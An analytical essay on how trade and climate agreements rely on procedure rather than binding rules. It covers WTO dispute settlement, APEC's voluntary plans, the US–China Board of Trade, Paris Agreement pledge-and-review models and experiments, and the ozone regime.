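When tariff ceilings began to hurt an importing country's industries, governments often agreed on ways around them. In 1981, the United States wanted to help its carmakers, and Japan agreed to limit its car exports there to 1.68 million a year. This was the most famous voluntary export restraint, an arrangement in which a country limits its own exports because an importing country has threatened harsher measures. Other restraints in the 1970s and 1980s covered steel, televisions, shoes and machine tools.

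GATT already had an escape clause for import surges, but a government that used it was supposed to restrict every supplier, and the exporting countries could demand compensation or retaliate. With an export restraint, the importing country could restrict one supplier and compensate it through higher prices. If the limit raised the price of each Japanese car by $1,000, Japanese firms would collect an extra $1.68 billion a year from American buyers on sales of 1.68 million cars. If a tariff had raised prices by the same amount, the money would have gone to the US Treasury.

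Neither government therefore had much reason to complain to GATT, although its rules prohibited most limits on the quantity of exports as well as imports. American car buyers did have reason to complain, but they had no right to bring a complaint under GATT.

The textile quotas that began in 1961 grew in the same way. From 1974 the Multi-Fibre Arrangement extended them from cotton to wool and synthetic fibres, and importing countries negotiated a separate quota with each supplier. Jackson noted that such an agreement could state that every member kept its rights under GATT, even though the agreement itself broke GATT's rules. An exporting country could have challenged its quota, but might well have ended up with a smaller one.

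The procedure worked smoothly. Governments consulted one another, put the quotas in writing and renewed them every few years. But the quotas reduced trade, and a successful bargain between two governments can harm everyone else.

Quotas on cars and shirts may have saved the tariff bindings by giving the pressure for protection another outlet, and tariffs did keep falling. But the textile quotas lasted in one form or another until the end of 2004, far longer than any emergency. They ended because governments agreed on a date in the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO. They also prohibited voluntary export restraints in that round and made the legal escape clause easier to use, since a government that follows its conditions can often restrict imports for three years before anyone may retaliate.

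### Exit and voice

That exchange of a stricter rule for an easier way out is close to the centre of Pauwelyn's (2005) account of the whole history. *The Transformation of World Trade* disputes the usual story in which law gradually replaced politics. It borrows two terms from Albert Hirschman. Members who dislike what an organisation does can leave (exit) or protest and try to change it (voice). Pauwelyn extends exit to include any easy way of escaping a rule.

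The original GATT gave governments plenty of exit, through many escape clauses and weak enforcement, but little voice, since on paper a simple majority could take decisions. Governments accepted this because they could ignore decisions they strongly opposed. As the rules became harder to escape, they insisted on more control. By 1995 they had accepted automatic rulings, but only in an organisation where every important decision needed consensus, which gave each of them a veto. Pauwelyn argues that they would not have accepted the WTO's court without this veto, which would explain why the organisation had both an efficient court and a slow legislature, a combination many observers thought strange.

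Pauwelyn thought in 2005 that the WTO had more law than its political support could sustain, and he warned that its most powerful members might abandon their obligations. In *A framework for WTO reform* (2026), he argues that this has now happened. Members can escape the rules again, and they can't agree on new ones.

He proposes that the system rely less on law and more on politics. Panels should rule within months and aim to restore the balance of concessions between two governments, not to develop trade law. If one government upset that balance, the other could withdraw concessions of equal value. A majority could adopt a ruling, or a large minority could block it. A member that vetoed a decision would have to explain in writing which vital interest was at stake. Members could also start voting on internal matters such as committee chairs, and some commitments could be political declarations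 with no legal force.

The United States does not fit this theory well. It had as much voice as any member, and it used its veto over appointments to shut down the appeals body, so it is not clear that more participation would have satisfied it. Pauwelyn's partial answer is that voice at the WTO was often nominal. In more than thirty years, members have never corrected a ruling they disliked by changing or reinterpreting the rule, because that also requires consensus. American officials who thought the judges had gone too far therefore had no practical way to get the rule changed.

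Exit also helps some members more than others. Pauwelyn says the threat of withdrawing concessions held the early GATT together. But Jackson had pointed out that this threat means little from a small country, and that the rich and powerful gain most when rules break down. Easy exit also did not stop members from breaking the rules. By 1979, when the GATT had weak courts and many escape clauses, Jackson thought each tolerated breach was making the next one easier.

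On bindings, Pauwelyn and Jackson hardly differ. Pauwelyn wants softer enforcement of tariff promises, and he would not do without them.

### Appealing into the void

The WTO has been running an unplanned test of softer enforcement since its appeals body stopped working in December 2019. In September 2020, a panel found that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke the rules. The United States appealed the next month, and the case has not advanced since. Governments have made more than twenty such appeals.

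Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, calls it a myth that the system no longer functions. In The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), she points out that members still use committees, private talks and panels. They had brought 55 new disputes by October 2026, but that is about eight a year, compared with more than twenty a year in the WTO's first 23 years. Governments raise as many concerns in the committees as before, but they bring far fewer disputes. Some of the fall may reflect the pandemic or a shortage of easy targets, but governments also gain less from winning a ruling that the loser can block.

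Some WTO members have created a substitute for the missing appeals court. In 2020, China, Brazil, the European Union and others set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which they promise to take appeals against one another to arbitrators and accept the award as final. In the first award, in December 2022, the arbitrators largely upheld a ruling against Colombia's duties on frozen chips from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. More than fifty WTO members now belong, counting each EU country, but the United States does not. Okonjo-Iweala has been urging Indonesia to join. When a panel ruled against its ban on exporting nickel ore in 2022, Indonesia blocked the ruling by appealing to the court that could no longer hear cases. The arrangement shows that many governments still want binding rulings when they could easily avoid them, but those that join are presumably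 the least likely to defy a court.

The WTO lists four subjects in the continuing talks on reforming the whole organisation: decision-making, foundational issues, development and a level playing field. Members welcomed progress at a meeting on 23 October 2026. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) says the talks have produced many ideas but, so far, little prospect of agreement. Earlier in October, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026), the United States criticised Okonjo-Iweala for accepting the deposit of an electronic commerce agreement made by only some members, and the EU defended her. Pauwelyn had proposed that no single member should be able to block such agreements.

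WTO members have still not finished negotiating on fishing subsidies. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Statement for Trade Negotiations Committee* (2026), the British ambassador recalled that talks began 25 years ago, when 18% of fish stocks were overfished. The share is now close to 40%. Members agreed on a partial treaty in 2022, which took effect in 2025, but it lapses after four years unless they complete it or decide to keep it. The deadline substitutes for the court in one respect, because it attaches a consequence to failure.

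### APEC's voluntary liberalisation

All these arguments concern an organisation with thousands of tariff bindings. Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) comes much closer to procedure alone, because it can't bind its members. Twelve governments founded it in 1989, and it now has 21 members. In 1994, at Bogor in Indonesia, its leaders set the goal of free and open trade and investment by 2010 for industrialised members and by 2020 for developing ones. A year later in Osaka, they agreed that each member would pursue this goal by writing its own action plan, reporting on it every year and submitting to review by the others.

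APEC's goals had deadlines but no measurable targets. Leaders never settled whether "free and open" meant zero tariffs, low tariffs or merely lower tariffs than before, so reviewers could assess whether a member was making progress but not whether it had met the goals. In 2010 leaders reviewed the five industrialised members and eight volunteers, and concluded that all thirteen had made "significant progress" and that more work remained. The thirteen included Japan, which still charged tariffs of several hundred per cent on rice.

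APEC's defenders wanted it to work differently from GATT. The Australian economists Peter Drysdale and Ross Garnaut argued that a country gains from opening its own market whatever the others do, so members don't need to extract concessions from one another. Garnaut called this a "prisoner's delight", in contrast to bargaining theory, where setting tariffs resembles a prisoner's dilemma. On this view, governments mostly need encouragement. They get it from seeing their neighbours prosper by cutting tariffs, and from summits, which help reformers at home make their case because the president will have to announce something there.

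Whether encouragement is enough to get a country to cut its tariffs depends largely on the country's size. In Staiger's analysis, a small country's tariff can't change world prices, so its own consumers pay all of it. The country may still want the tariff, to help an industry or raise revenue, but a trade agreement has nothing to correct. A large country can gain from an optimum tariff at foreigners' expense. Encouragement might therefore be enough for Singapore or New Zealand, but the United States, Japan and China have a reason to keep their tariffs unless they get something in return.

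The average tariff of APEC's members fell from 16.9% in 1989 to 6.6% in 2008. Without a comparison with non-members, this is weak evidence that APEC lowered tariffs, because members were also carrying out their Uruguay Round promises and several were reforming for their own reasons. India, which has never belonged to APEC, cut its average tariff from about 80% to about 13% over much the same period.

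The political scientist John Ravenhill, a sharp critic of APEC, found that the action plans contained little beyond what governments had already promised at the WTO or intended to do anyway. APEC's effect is also hard to isolate in studies of trade flows. In the 1990s the economist Jeffrey Frankel and his colleagues estimated that APEC's members traded with one another far more than their size and distance would predict, but the members had already done so before APEC existed.

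Some individual cases are more favourable. At the Osaka summit in 1995, China announced that it would cut its average tariff from about 36% to 23%, and it did so the following April. It was not yet in the WTO and had made no binding promise, but it was trying to join and so had another reason to make a good impression. In November 1996 APEC's leaders called for an agreement to abolish tariffs on computers and other information technology. WTO members concluded one within weeks, and that agreement, rather than APEC's call, contained the limits. C. Fred Bergsten, an American economist who had chaired APEC's group of outside advisers, regarded this as proof that APEC could initiate agreements for the WTO to complete.

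APEC then tried to repeat this on a larger scale. In 1997 its members chose fifteen sectors for early liberalisation and fast-tracked nine of them, including chemicals, toys, medical equipment, fish and forest products. The United States and several others wanted every member to accept all nine, because otherwise each government would open the sectors where it already exported and leave out those where imports would hurt its own producers. Japan refused to cut tariffs on fish and forest products, and pointed out that APEC was supposed to be voluntary. In November 1998 ministers gave up and sent the tariff cuts to the WTO, where members did not agree on them either.

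The Asian financial crisis had begun in the meantime, which made it a bad time to ask for concessions, but members would have disagreed even without it. As long as each member chose its own reforms, none had to do anything unpopular. Once members wanted to exchange concessions, with Japan cutting its fish tariffs partly in return for something else, they needed a way to hold one another to a package, and APEC did not provide one.

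A more modest attempt succeeded. In 2012 APEC leaders agreed to cut tariffs on 54 environmental goods to 5% or less by the end of 2015, and most members did so. The agreement was not legally binding, but unlike the Bogor goals, it set a tariff ceiling and a deadline for named products. It also left out most of the goods that members were eager to protect.

APEC has lasted very well as a forum. The presidents of the United States, China and Russia all came to its summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. Its members have discussed an APEC free-trade area for over twenty years without creating one, as ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) notes. Many of them have meanwhile signed binding trade agreements with one another elsewhere. APEC once sent its hardest problems to the WTO, but its leaders' declaration again made no mention of the WTO or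 the multilateral trading system, according to Jiji Press' *APEC Leaders Omit WTO Role in Declaration for 2nd Straight Year*.

### The US–China Board of Trade

The newest experiment involves only the United States and China. In 2025 they raised tariffs on each other, in some cases to 145%, before agreeing on a truce. Bloomberg's *Trump, Xi to Set Up Trade and Investment Boards, China Says* (2026) reports that they agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to set up a Board of Trade, although officials still had to work out the details. The two governments would use the board to identify tariffs that both could cut.

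Evenett (2026), in *The Missing Deliverable*, noted that the summit had ended without a formal launch, thought the scale modest, and doubted that the two governments needed a new institution. He thought its most likely purpose was to undo some of the 2025 tariffs gradually and under political control.

By September the Board had produced proposals from each government to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods. Ziady's *US and China agree to cut tariffs on $60 billion* reports that China's list has 1,619 items, including corn, wheat, frozen meat and medical devices, and the American list has 77, including toys, tableware and electric shavers. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the deal would improve access for about 30% of American exports to China. The governments also extended their truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Business Times' *China, US agree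 to cut tariffs on US$60 billion of goods* (2026).

About 90% of the products would return to ordinary most-favoured-nation rates. The Board is therefore negotiating a return, for a fraction of trade, to treatment that both countries had already promised. China won its case against the American tariffs in 2020 but could not enforce the ruling.

Neither side has wanted to move first. In Xinhua's *China open to more U.S. farm imports if reciprocal tariff cuts implemented* (2026), a Chinese spokesperson made larger farm purchases conditional on the tariff cuts. China had agreed to buy $17 billion a year of American farm goods besides soybeans, but Reuters' *China, US discuss tariffs, farm trade ahead of Xi-Trump meeting in Shenzhen* (2026) found from customs data that those purchases were heading for a seven-year low. China's commerce ministry called the talks at the Board's first meeting, on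 13 November, candid and constructive but did not mention any agreement. It used almost the same words about a meeting of the Board's agricultural working group ten days later, according to *China, US hold first agricultural working group meeting under Board of Trade* (2026).

On 25 November the United States proposed new tariffs on many countries, including a 20% rate for China that could rise to 40%. According to The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (2026), Greer said that the tariffs fell within the existing understanding with Beijing and that about $30 billion of Chinese goods would be exempt. China threatened "necessary measures" in response. The bargaining chips Jackson described were old barriers that governments were slow to remove, whereas here a government could announce a new tariff and offer relief from it as a concession.

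China had seen this danger in May. According to *China, US seal sweeping trade deal with Boeing order, tariff cuts*, it asked that future American tariffs, whatever their legal basis, not exceed the level the two governments had agreed on in Kuala Lumpur the previous year. That would have been a substantive limit, much like a tariff binding. Greer's remark suggests that the two governments interpret their understanding differently.

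It is too early to call the Board a failure, since it had met only once by the end of November. Talks may also be useful even when they change no tariffs. The truce has held for more than a year. The economist Dan Wang of Eurasia Group did not expect the new tariffs to derail relations, because she had seen similar moves before earlier summits. But Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, said in The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that Xi's aim had been to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". On 30 November, according to Global Times' *China-US trade consensuses help ease global tariff pressure to lowest level*, the September tariff cuts were still awaiting domestic legal procedures in both countries.

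## Pledge and review in climate policy: theory, experiments and record

APEC's members write their own plans for opening their markets and then review one another's progress. The Paris Agreement of 2015 uses much the same procedure, called pledge and review, for greenhouse gas emissions. It is the largest ongoing test of the idea, because nearly every country joined and governments have been making and revising pledges for more than ten years.

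Under the Paris Agreement, each party must submit a pledge, officially a "nationally determined contribution", replace it every five years, and report on its progress. Technical experts check the reports, other parties discuss them, and every five years the parties take stock of what they have achieved together. These duties are legally binding, but each government chooses the content of its pledge. In the first round, the European Union promised to cut its emissions by 40% from their 1990 level, while the United States promised 26–28% from their 2005 level. Each party must take measures aimed at reaching its target, but it isn't legally obliged to reach it.

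Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, by contrast, governments bargained over one another's targets. These were legally binding and required 37 countries to cut emissions by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels.

The Paris Agreement combines procedure with a shared goal of keeping global warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Each new pledge is also supposed to go further than the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". The goal gives reviewers a standard for the world as a whole, which APEC's reviewers never had for "free and open" trade. But it doesn't divide the work among countries. If the world needs to cut emissions by 45% and the pledges add up to 15%, the shortfall of 30 percentage points is clear, but each government can say that the others should make it up.

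### What each country pledges

The economist Bård Harstad built the standard model of pledge and review. In ordinary bargaining, a negotiator can propose a whole package, such as a 7% cut by one country in return for an 8% cut by another. In Harstad's *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2018), each party proposes only its own contribution, and all do so at the same time. Each party then accepts or rejects the complete set of pledges. If any party rejects it, all must wait before trying again.

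With full information, this procedure leads countries to pledge only what they would have done anyway. Suppose ten countries all expect one another to pledge a cut of 4 units, and one pledges 3.9 instead. The others lose a little, but they would lose more by waiting for another round, so they accept. Every country can make the same calculation about any pledge above business as usual, so pledges fall to that level.

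The result improves if countries are unsure how patient the others will be. A government's tolerance for delay depends on elections, recessions and other demands on its attention. Under this uncertainty, a country that trims its pledge risks another country rejecting the whole set, so it gives some weight to what the others want. Harstad finds that each party's pledge maximises its own payoff multiplied by each other party's payoff raised to the power w. In standard bargaining w is 1, while under pledge and review it lies between 0 and ½ if the uncertainty about patience is symmetric and has a single peak. It is close to 0 if there is little uncertainty.

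A later version of the paper, Harstad's *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2020), works this out for a simple case in which all countries are alike. Let x be the cut that a country pledges beyond business as usual. Leaving out a constant, its payoff is

U = α × (sum of the others' pledges) − (β/2) × x²

where α is what it gains from each unit that another country cuts, and β determines how fast its own costs rise. The country has already made all the cuts that pay for themselves, so any extra cut is a net loss to it. One more unit costs it βx and gives each of the n − 1 other countries α. It counts their gains at the weight w, so it stops where βx = w(n − 1)α, which gives a pledge of

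x = w(n − 1)α/β

With ten countries and α = β, each pledges 9 under standard bargaining, 4.5 if w is ½, and nothing if w is 0. If α and β are both 1, the payoffs are 40.5, about 30.4 and 0. Halving the pledges reduces the gain by only a quarter, because the last units are the most expensive to cut.

The result in Harstad's model depends entirely on the possibility of rejection, and Paris has only a weak version of it. Countries announced their first pledges before the agreement was signed, so any of them could have seen the full set and refused to join. A small group of countries had blocked a similar deal at the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009. But nobody votes on the pledges that governments have submitted since Paris. A government that finds them inadequate can complain, pledge less itself or leave. Harstad's model therefore fits the original negotiations better than the later rounds,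 in which w may well be lower.

### Depth and participation

So far the ten countries have had no choice about taking part. If they can stay out and still benefit from everyone else's cuts, a demanding agreement may lose most of its members.

Under standard bargaining with α and β both equal to 1, three members would pledge 2 each, and each would get a payoff of 2 × 2 − 2 = 2. A member that left would also get 2, since the remaining two would pledge 1 each, so it would gain nothing by leaving. With four members, each pledges 3 and gets 4.5, but a country that left would get 6 from the other three without cutting anything, so the agreement can't hold more than three members. In general, it can hold 1 + 2/w members.

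| Weight on others' payoffs (w) | Members | Pledge per member | Total pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| ½ | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 1/10 | 21 | 2 | 42 |

Each member pledges the same amount in every row because the larger membership exactly offsets the lower weight. With a different cost curve, the pledge would rise or fall, but a lower weight would still attract more members. Harstad concludes that a less demanding procedure can produce larger total cuts.

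This stops being true once there are no more countries to attract. If the same ten countries would join either way, they do better pledging 9 than 4.5. Harstad uses this trade-off to explain why governments chose Kyoto in the 1990s and Paris later. By then, emerging economies had become important enough to be worth attracting, and seven countries that had signed Kyoto, including Canada, Japan and Russia, had declined to take part in its second period. He uses the number of parties to Paris, 195, to estimate that w is about 1/97. The committed countries, which would join under either procedure, should then prefer pledge and review if there are at most 28 of them. The European Union had 28 members at the time, which he calls a coincidence.

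Harstad used the number of members to estimate w, so that number can't also serve as evidence for the model. The estimate is also discouraging because, with α = β, it implies that each of the 195 countries would pledge 2 units, compared with 194 under full cooperation.

Eichner and Schopf (2020), in *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements*, reach the opposite conclusion by changing an assumption about green investment. The cost of new investment depends only on how much a country invests in Harstad's model, but in theirs it also depends on how much green technology the country already has.

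The change matters because countries face a problem much like that of Hart and Moore's buyer, who has to invest before the price is settled. A country that builds wind farms can expect to make larger cuts under the next agreement, so as the current one nears its end, it invests no more than it would have without an agreement. Eichner and Schopf show that members can use this as a threat. If one leaves, the rest sign only a short agreement until it returns, and the fall in investment hurts the country that left too. This threat can keep 37 countries in the agreement under standard bargaining, whereas Harstad's model could keep only three.

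Under their formula, the total pledged by m members is proportional to w × m × (m − 1). This gives 1,332 for 37 members with w at 1, and 390 for 195 members with w at 1/97, so the smaller agreement cuts more than three times as much. Paris does better for its members in some of the cases they consider, but only if w is above about 0.017.

Both models represent Kyoto too favorably by treating it as standard bargaining with w = 1. Its targets were modest, and the United States never ratified it. The comparison depends mostly on how many countries a demanding agreement could keep, and nobody has tried one.

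### Pledges in the laboratory

Experiments can supply the baseline that the real agreement lacks, because researchers can have some groups play with a review procedure and others without.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested a review in which players could only express an opinion. They divided 195 students in Germany into 39 groups of five. Each student had five chips worth €0.10 and fifteen worth €1, and every chip given up paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group gave up 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20. Above 50, the risk of this loss fell steadily, reaching zero if the group gave up all 100. Each group had only 25 of the €0.10 chips, so it had to give up some €1 chips to reduce the risk.

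The groups chose a target, then each student made a pledge, and then the students contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four versions, students also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6, after the pledges, between the two stages, or at the end.

Review raised proposed targets more than it raised pledges or contributions. Students in groups without grades proposed targets of 79 chips on average, and those who expected grades after the pledges or at the end proposed about 13 more. But each extra chip in the target added only about 0.2 to a student's pledge, and each extra chip pledged was associated with about 0.3 more contributed. The increase in contributions was not statistically significant in any version. The largest increase, 19%, came with grades at the end and lowered the average risk of catastrophe from 84% to 62%. That would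 be a valuable improvement, but each version had only about ten groups, and a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

The grades were sensible. Students graded midway were judged on their contributions rather than their pledges, and high pledges lowered a student's grade at the end because many had not kept them. Much of the shortfall came from free riders. The six groups that gave up 50 chips or fewer had an average of 1.7 members who contributed almost nothing in the first stage. The others then cut back too, and bad grades did little to stop this.

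*Pledge-and-review in the laboratory* (Lippert and Tremewan, 2021) gave players a stronger sanction, the power to reject the pledges. At the University of Auckland, 310 participants played 20 rounds in pairs, with a new partner drawn at random each time. Each had 12 units and could contribute some to a common pot, which paid each player three quarters of the total. In the basic game, contributions took effect at once. With pledge and review, the players saw each other's pledges and voted on them. If both accepted, they had to contribute what they had pledged. If either refused, both kept their 12 units.

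Contributions averaged 2.6 in the basic game and 5.5 with pledge and review, where payoffs were also about 10% higher. Contributions fell over the 20 rounds in the basic game, as they usually do in such experiments, but not with pledge and review.

Suppose one player pledges all 12 units and the other pledges 6. If both accept, the first gets 13.5 and the second 19.5. If the first player refuses, they give up 1.5 and the other loses 7.5, so a generous player can punish a mean one at little loss to themselves. More importantly, a player can pledge generously without the risk of being the only one to contribute. Many people in these experiments are "conditional cooperators", who will contribute if others do, and the vote lets them find out whether others will before they contribute themselves.

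These results only partly support Harstad. In his model, the procedure works because of uncertainty, but in the experiment it worked best without any. In another version, a refusal gave each player either 6 or 18 units, and players learned which only after they had pledged. In theory they should have pledged everything, but they pledged about half, and contributions averaged 3.3, partly because some players who would have received 18 units by refusing kindly accepted low offers from partners who would have received 6.

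The newest of these experiments is closer to the real agreement. In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) studied 371 participants in Singapore in groups of three. Each participant chose to produce between 0 and 40 units. Producing more earned more but raised the risk that any member would suffer a disaster and lose that round's earnings. Selfish players should produce 25.8 units each, which makes the risk 60%. The group does best at 19.2 units each, which makes the risk 33%.

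After three ordinary rounds, some groups began making pledges. The members voted on the set of pledges, and if a majority approved it, each member could still choose whether to join. Some groups also had fines for exceeding a pledge. In some groups, players awarded one another reputation points, and a tree was planted in the winner's name.

Neither pledges nor fines reduced production. Players averaged 23.5 units without any agreement, 23.6 with pledges, and 24.0 with pledges and fines. With pledges alone, 85% of players joined, and they kept their pledges 90% of the time. With fines, they kept them 98% of the time. Compliance was high because the pledges were too easy. They averaged 25.4 units, more than players were already producing, and only a third were below the player's own earlier output. This is a laboratory example of the selection problem that Downs and colleagues described. The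 same problem could affect any arrangement whose members set their own limits, including AI companies' safety thresholds.

These experiments disagree mainly because their rules for low pledges differ. In Auckland, either player could veto a low pledge, and accepted pledges were binding. In Germany, the other players could only give it a bad grade. In Singapore, a majority could reject the pledges, but anyone could then stay out, and there was no fine for a pledge that was too easy. The Paris Agreement gives governments neither a veto over one another's pledges nor a guarantee that others will keep theirs, so the less encouraging experiments in Germany and Singapore are better guides to it. Group size probably matters too, because a refusal between two players punishes only the one who pledged too little, while a refusal among 195 countries would hurt everyone.

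Paris also relies on pledges growing over time. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, tested whether trust built on easy problems carries over to hard ones. Some players began with a stage in which they kept a larger share of the benefits of their own contributions, as countries do when they cut pollutants such as soot. This didn't build more trust, and these players cooperated less when the problem became harder. Pledge and review didn't significantly raise cooperation by itself, but it did cancel out the drop in cooperation caused by the easy start.

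A rule that pledges may only go up can make people cautious. In *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024) had 368 participants play in groups of four for five rounds, each with 100 units per round to keep or contribute. Without the rule, contributions fell from 46.4 to 11.1. When nobody could contribute less than in the previous round, they rose from 20.9 to 35.6. The averages were almost the same, 31.5 and 28.7, because players who knew they could not reduce a contribution later started with a smaller one.

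Splitting each round into five smaller decisions worked much better, raising the average to 59.5. Players could contribute a little, see what the others did, and then contribute more. Gallier and colleagues take this as support for more frequent climate pledges. But governments can't rebuild their power plants several times a year, so the gain would probably be smaller in practice.

The experiments involved students playing for a few euros or dollars, while governments have voters and industries to consider and decades of dealings with one another. The results can't be used to estimate how much the Paris Agreement has reduced emissions, but they cast doubt on whether public pledges and criticism are enough by themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review was harmful, and recommended adding other agreements to it, such as the limits on refrigerant gases that governments were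 then negotiating under the Montreal Protocol.

### The pledges so far

In 2025, governments were due to submit targets for 2035. Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to 'move the needle' on warming* reports that only 60 parties had submitted or announced one by the end of September, although they produced 63% of global emissions. Ten G20 members had done so, but Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025) reports that none had strengthened its target for 2030.

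Some of the new pledges looked like those in the Singapore experiment. The Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025) reports that analysts thought China could easily reach its target of cutting emissions by at least 7% by 2035, and that Russia's and Turkey's pledges appeared weaker than their existing policies.

Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the pledges with what the temperature goal requires. Its 2025 report projected warming of 2.3–2.5°C by 2100 if governments kept their pledges, down from 2.6–2.8°C a year earlier. A change in method accounted for 0.1°C of this improvement, and UNEP expected the departure of the United States to cancel another 0.1°C.

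The 2026 report, released in October, gave a worse outlook. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), UNEP projects 2.6°C of warming if governments keep their pledges and make similar efforts afterwards, and 2.8°C under current policies. It has given up on keeping warming below 1.5°C and hopes instead to limit the peak to 1.7–1.8°C and bring temperatures back down by 2100. That would require emissions to fall by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035, compared with 2025. The pledges, if kept, would cut emissions by 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035.

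The difference between 2.8°C and 2.6°C is a rough measure of how far the pledges go beyond governments' current policies, and it is small. But some of those policies may exist because of the Paris Agreement. UNEP argued in 2025 that the agreement had played a key role in lowering projected warming and encouraging renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Since 2015, the world's renewable electricity capacity has grown three times as fast as expected, and solar power seven times as fast, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions*.

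It is hard to know how much of this Paris caused. Solar panels have become much cheaper, and many governments would have bought them anyway. The agreement may have helped by convincing investors that demand would keep growing, but nearly every country joined, so there is no good comparison group to measure its effect. Paris probably had some effect in its early years, but the latest round of pledges seems to have added little.

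The gap between what governments had pledged and what their policies would achieve narrowed in 2026. The United States had been missing its target but no longer had one, and UNEP attributed the narrower gap largely to replacing the American pledge in its calculations with current American policies.

### The American withdrawal

The United States formally left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. It had pledged to cut its emissions by at least 61% from their 2005 level by 2035, and had cut them by 17% when it abandoned the target. The Trump administration was also trying to withdraw from all UN climate work and planned to skip the November 2026 climate talks in Turkey, according to KJZZ's *United Nations report highlights significant increase in U.S. climate pollution* (2026).

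American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, which was 70% of the total increase among the countries whose emissions went up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). UNEP attributes the rise to growing demand for electricity and a recovery in coal power, which the administration has encouraged. The withdrawal didn't cause the rise, since it took effect only the following January. The American pledge was still in place throughout 2025, but it evidently didn't restrain the government much.

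The departure is hard to reconcile with the theory that undemanding agreements keep their members. The United States could have stayed in and replaced its pledge with a much weaker one, which would have required almost nothing of it, but it left, complaining of unfair burdens on Americans. In Harstad's model, countries compare the costs and benefits of cutting emissions, while a real government may also want to show its voters that it rejects the whole enterprise. A government with that aim would leave however little the procedure required.

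So far other large economies have not obviously followed. The rest of the top 20 all either reduced their emissions in 2025 or slowed the growth of their emissions. This is only one year, and some had other reasons for doing so. Inger Andersen, who heads UNEP, pointed to worries about energy supplies during the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and the European Union had invested in wind and solar power partly in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

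### The International Court of Justice limits discretion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations under international law. It held unanimously that states have limited discretion over the content of their pledges under the Paris Agreement. Many governments had assumed that submitting any pledge met their obligations under the agreement.

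A pledge must reflect the highest ambition possible for the party and go beyond the party's previous pledge. Together, the pledges must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C, which the Court treated as the agreement's main temperature goal. Governments must also make a serious effort to carry them out, and the Court expects more of countries with greater responsibility for past emissions and more means to act. The Court had said in Bolivia's case against Chile that a duty to negotiate generally leaves the result open, but it found that the duty to submit a climate pledge limits what the pledge can contain, because the parties had also agreed on a goal.

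The Court added that countries outside the climate treaties still have a duty under customary law to prevent serious harm to the climate. A country that stays out and doesn't cooperate in an equivalent way has to show that its policies meet that duty. On this view, the United States still has this duty after leaving the Paris Agreement, but it would be very hard to sue because it doesn't accept the Court's general jurisdiction.

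Advisory opinions are not binding, and the Court gave no formula for dividing the necessary cuts among countries. A government can still argue that its own share is small. But even without a formula, it can hardly claim that a pledge is its highest possible ambition if its existing policies will already achieve more. National courts may find it easier to compare a pledge with existing policies than to divide the world's remaining emissions among countries.

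It is too early to know whether the opinion will change what governments pledge. Most of the 2025 pledges were due within months of the opinion, and officials had already done much of the work on them. The parties will next take stock of their progress in 2028, according to National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*. By then they will also have to decide what the 1.5°C standard requires of a pledge when the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C.

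## How procedures acquire rules or lose their effect

Procedures can gain substance over time, most strikingly in the ozone regime. In 1985 governments signed a treaty with no numerical limits, and by 1996 industrial countries had almost stopped using the main chemicals that destroy ozone. The International Court of Justice also gave more substance to a duty that governments had accepted ten years earlier when it found limits on what they may pledge under the Paris Agreement. Procedures can also lose their effect, with officials still meeting long after the meetings have stopped influencing policy.

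### From Vienna to Montreal

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases once used in refrigerators, spray cans and solvents. In the 1970s chemists worked out that CFCs could rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States soon banned them in most spray cans. Britain, France and Italy, which also had large producers, were less worried, and negotiators could not agree on international controls.

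In March 1985 governments settled for a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and procedures first and leaves specific limits to later protocols. The convention (UNEP, *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act*, 1985) obliges members to cooperate in research, exchange information and report on their actions. They must also take "appropriate measures", which it doesn't define, to prevent harm from damage to the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 then required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. In 1992 its members replaced this target with a complete phase-out by 1996.

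The convention's formal machinery can't have contributed to the signing of the protocol. The convention entered into force only in 1988, according to the Government of Canada's *Protecting the ozone layer*, and the conference of its members had not yet met when the protocol was signed.

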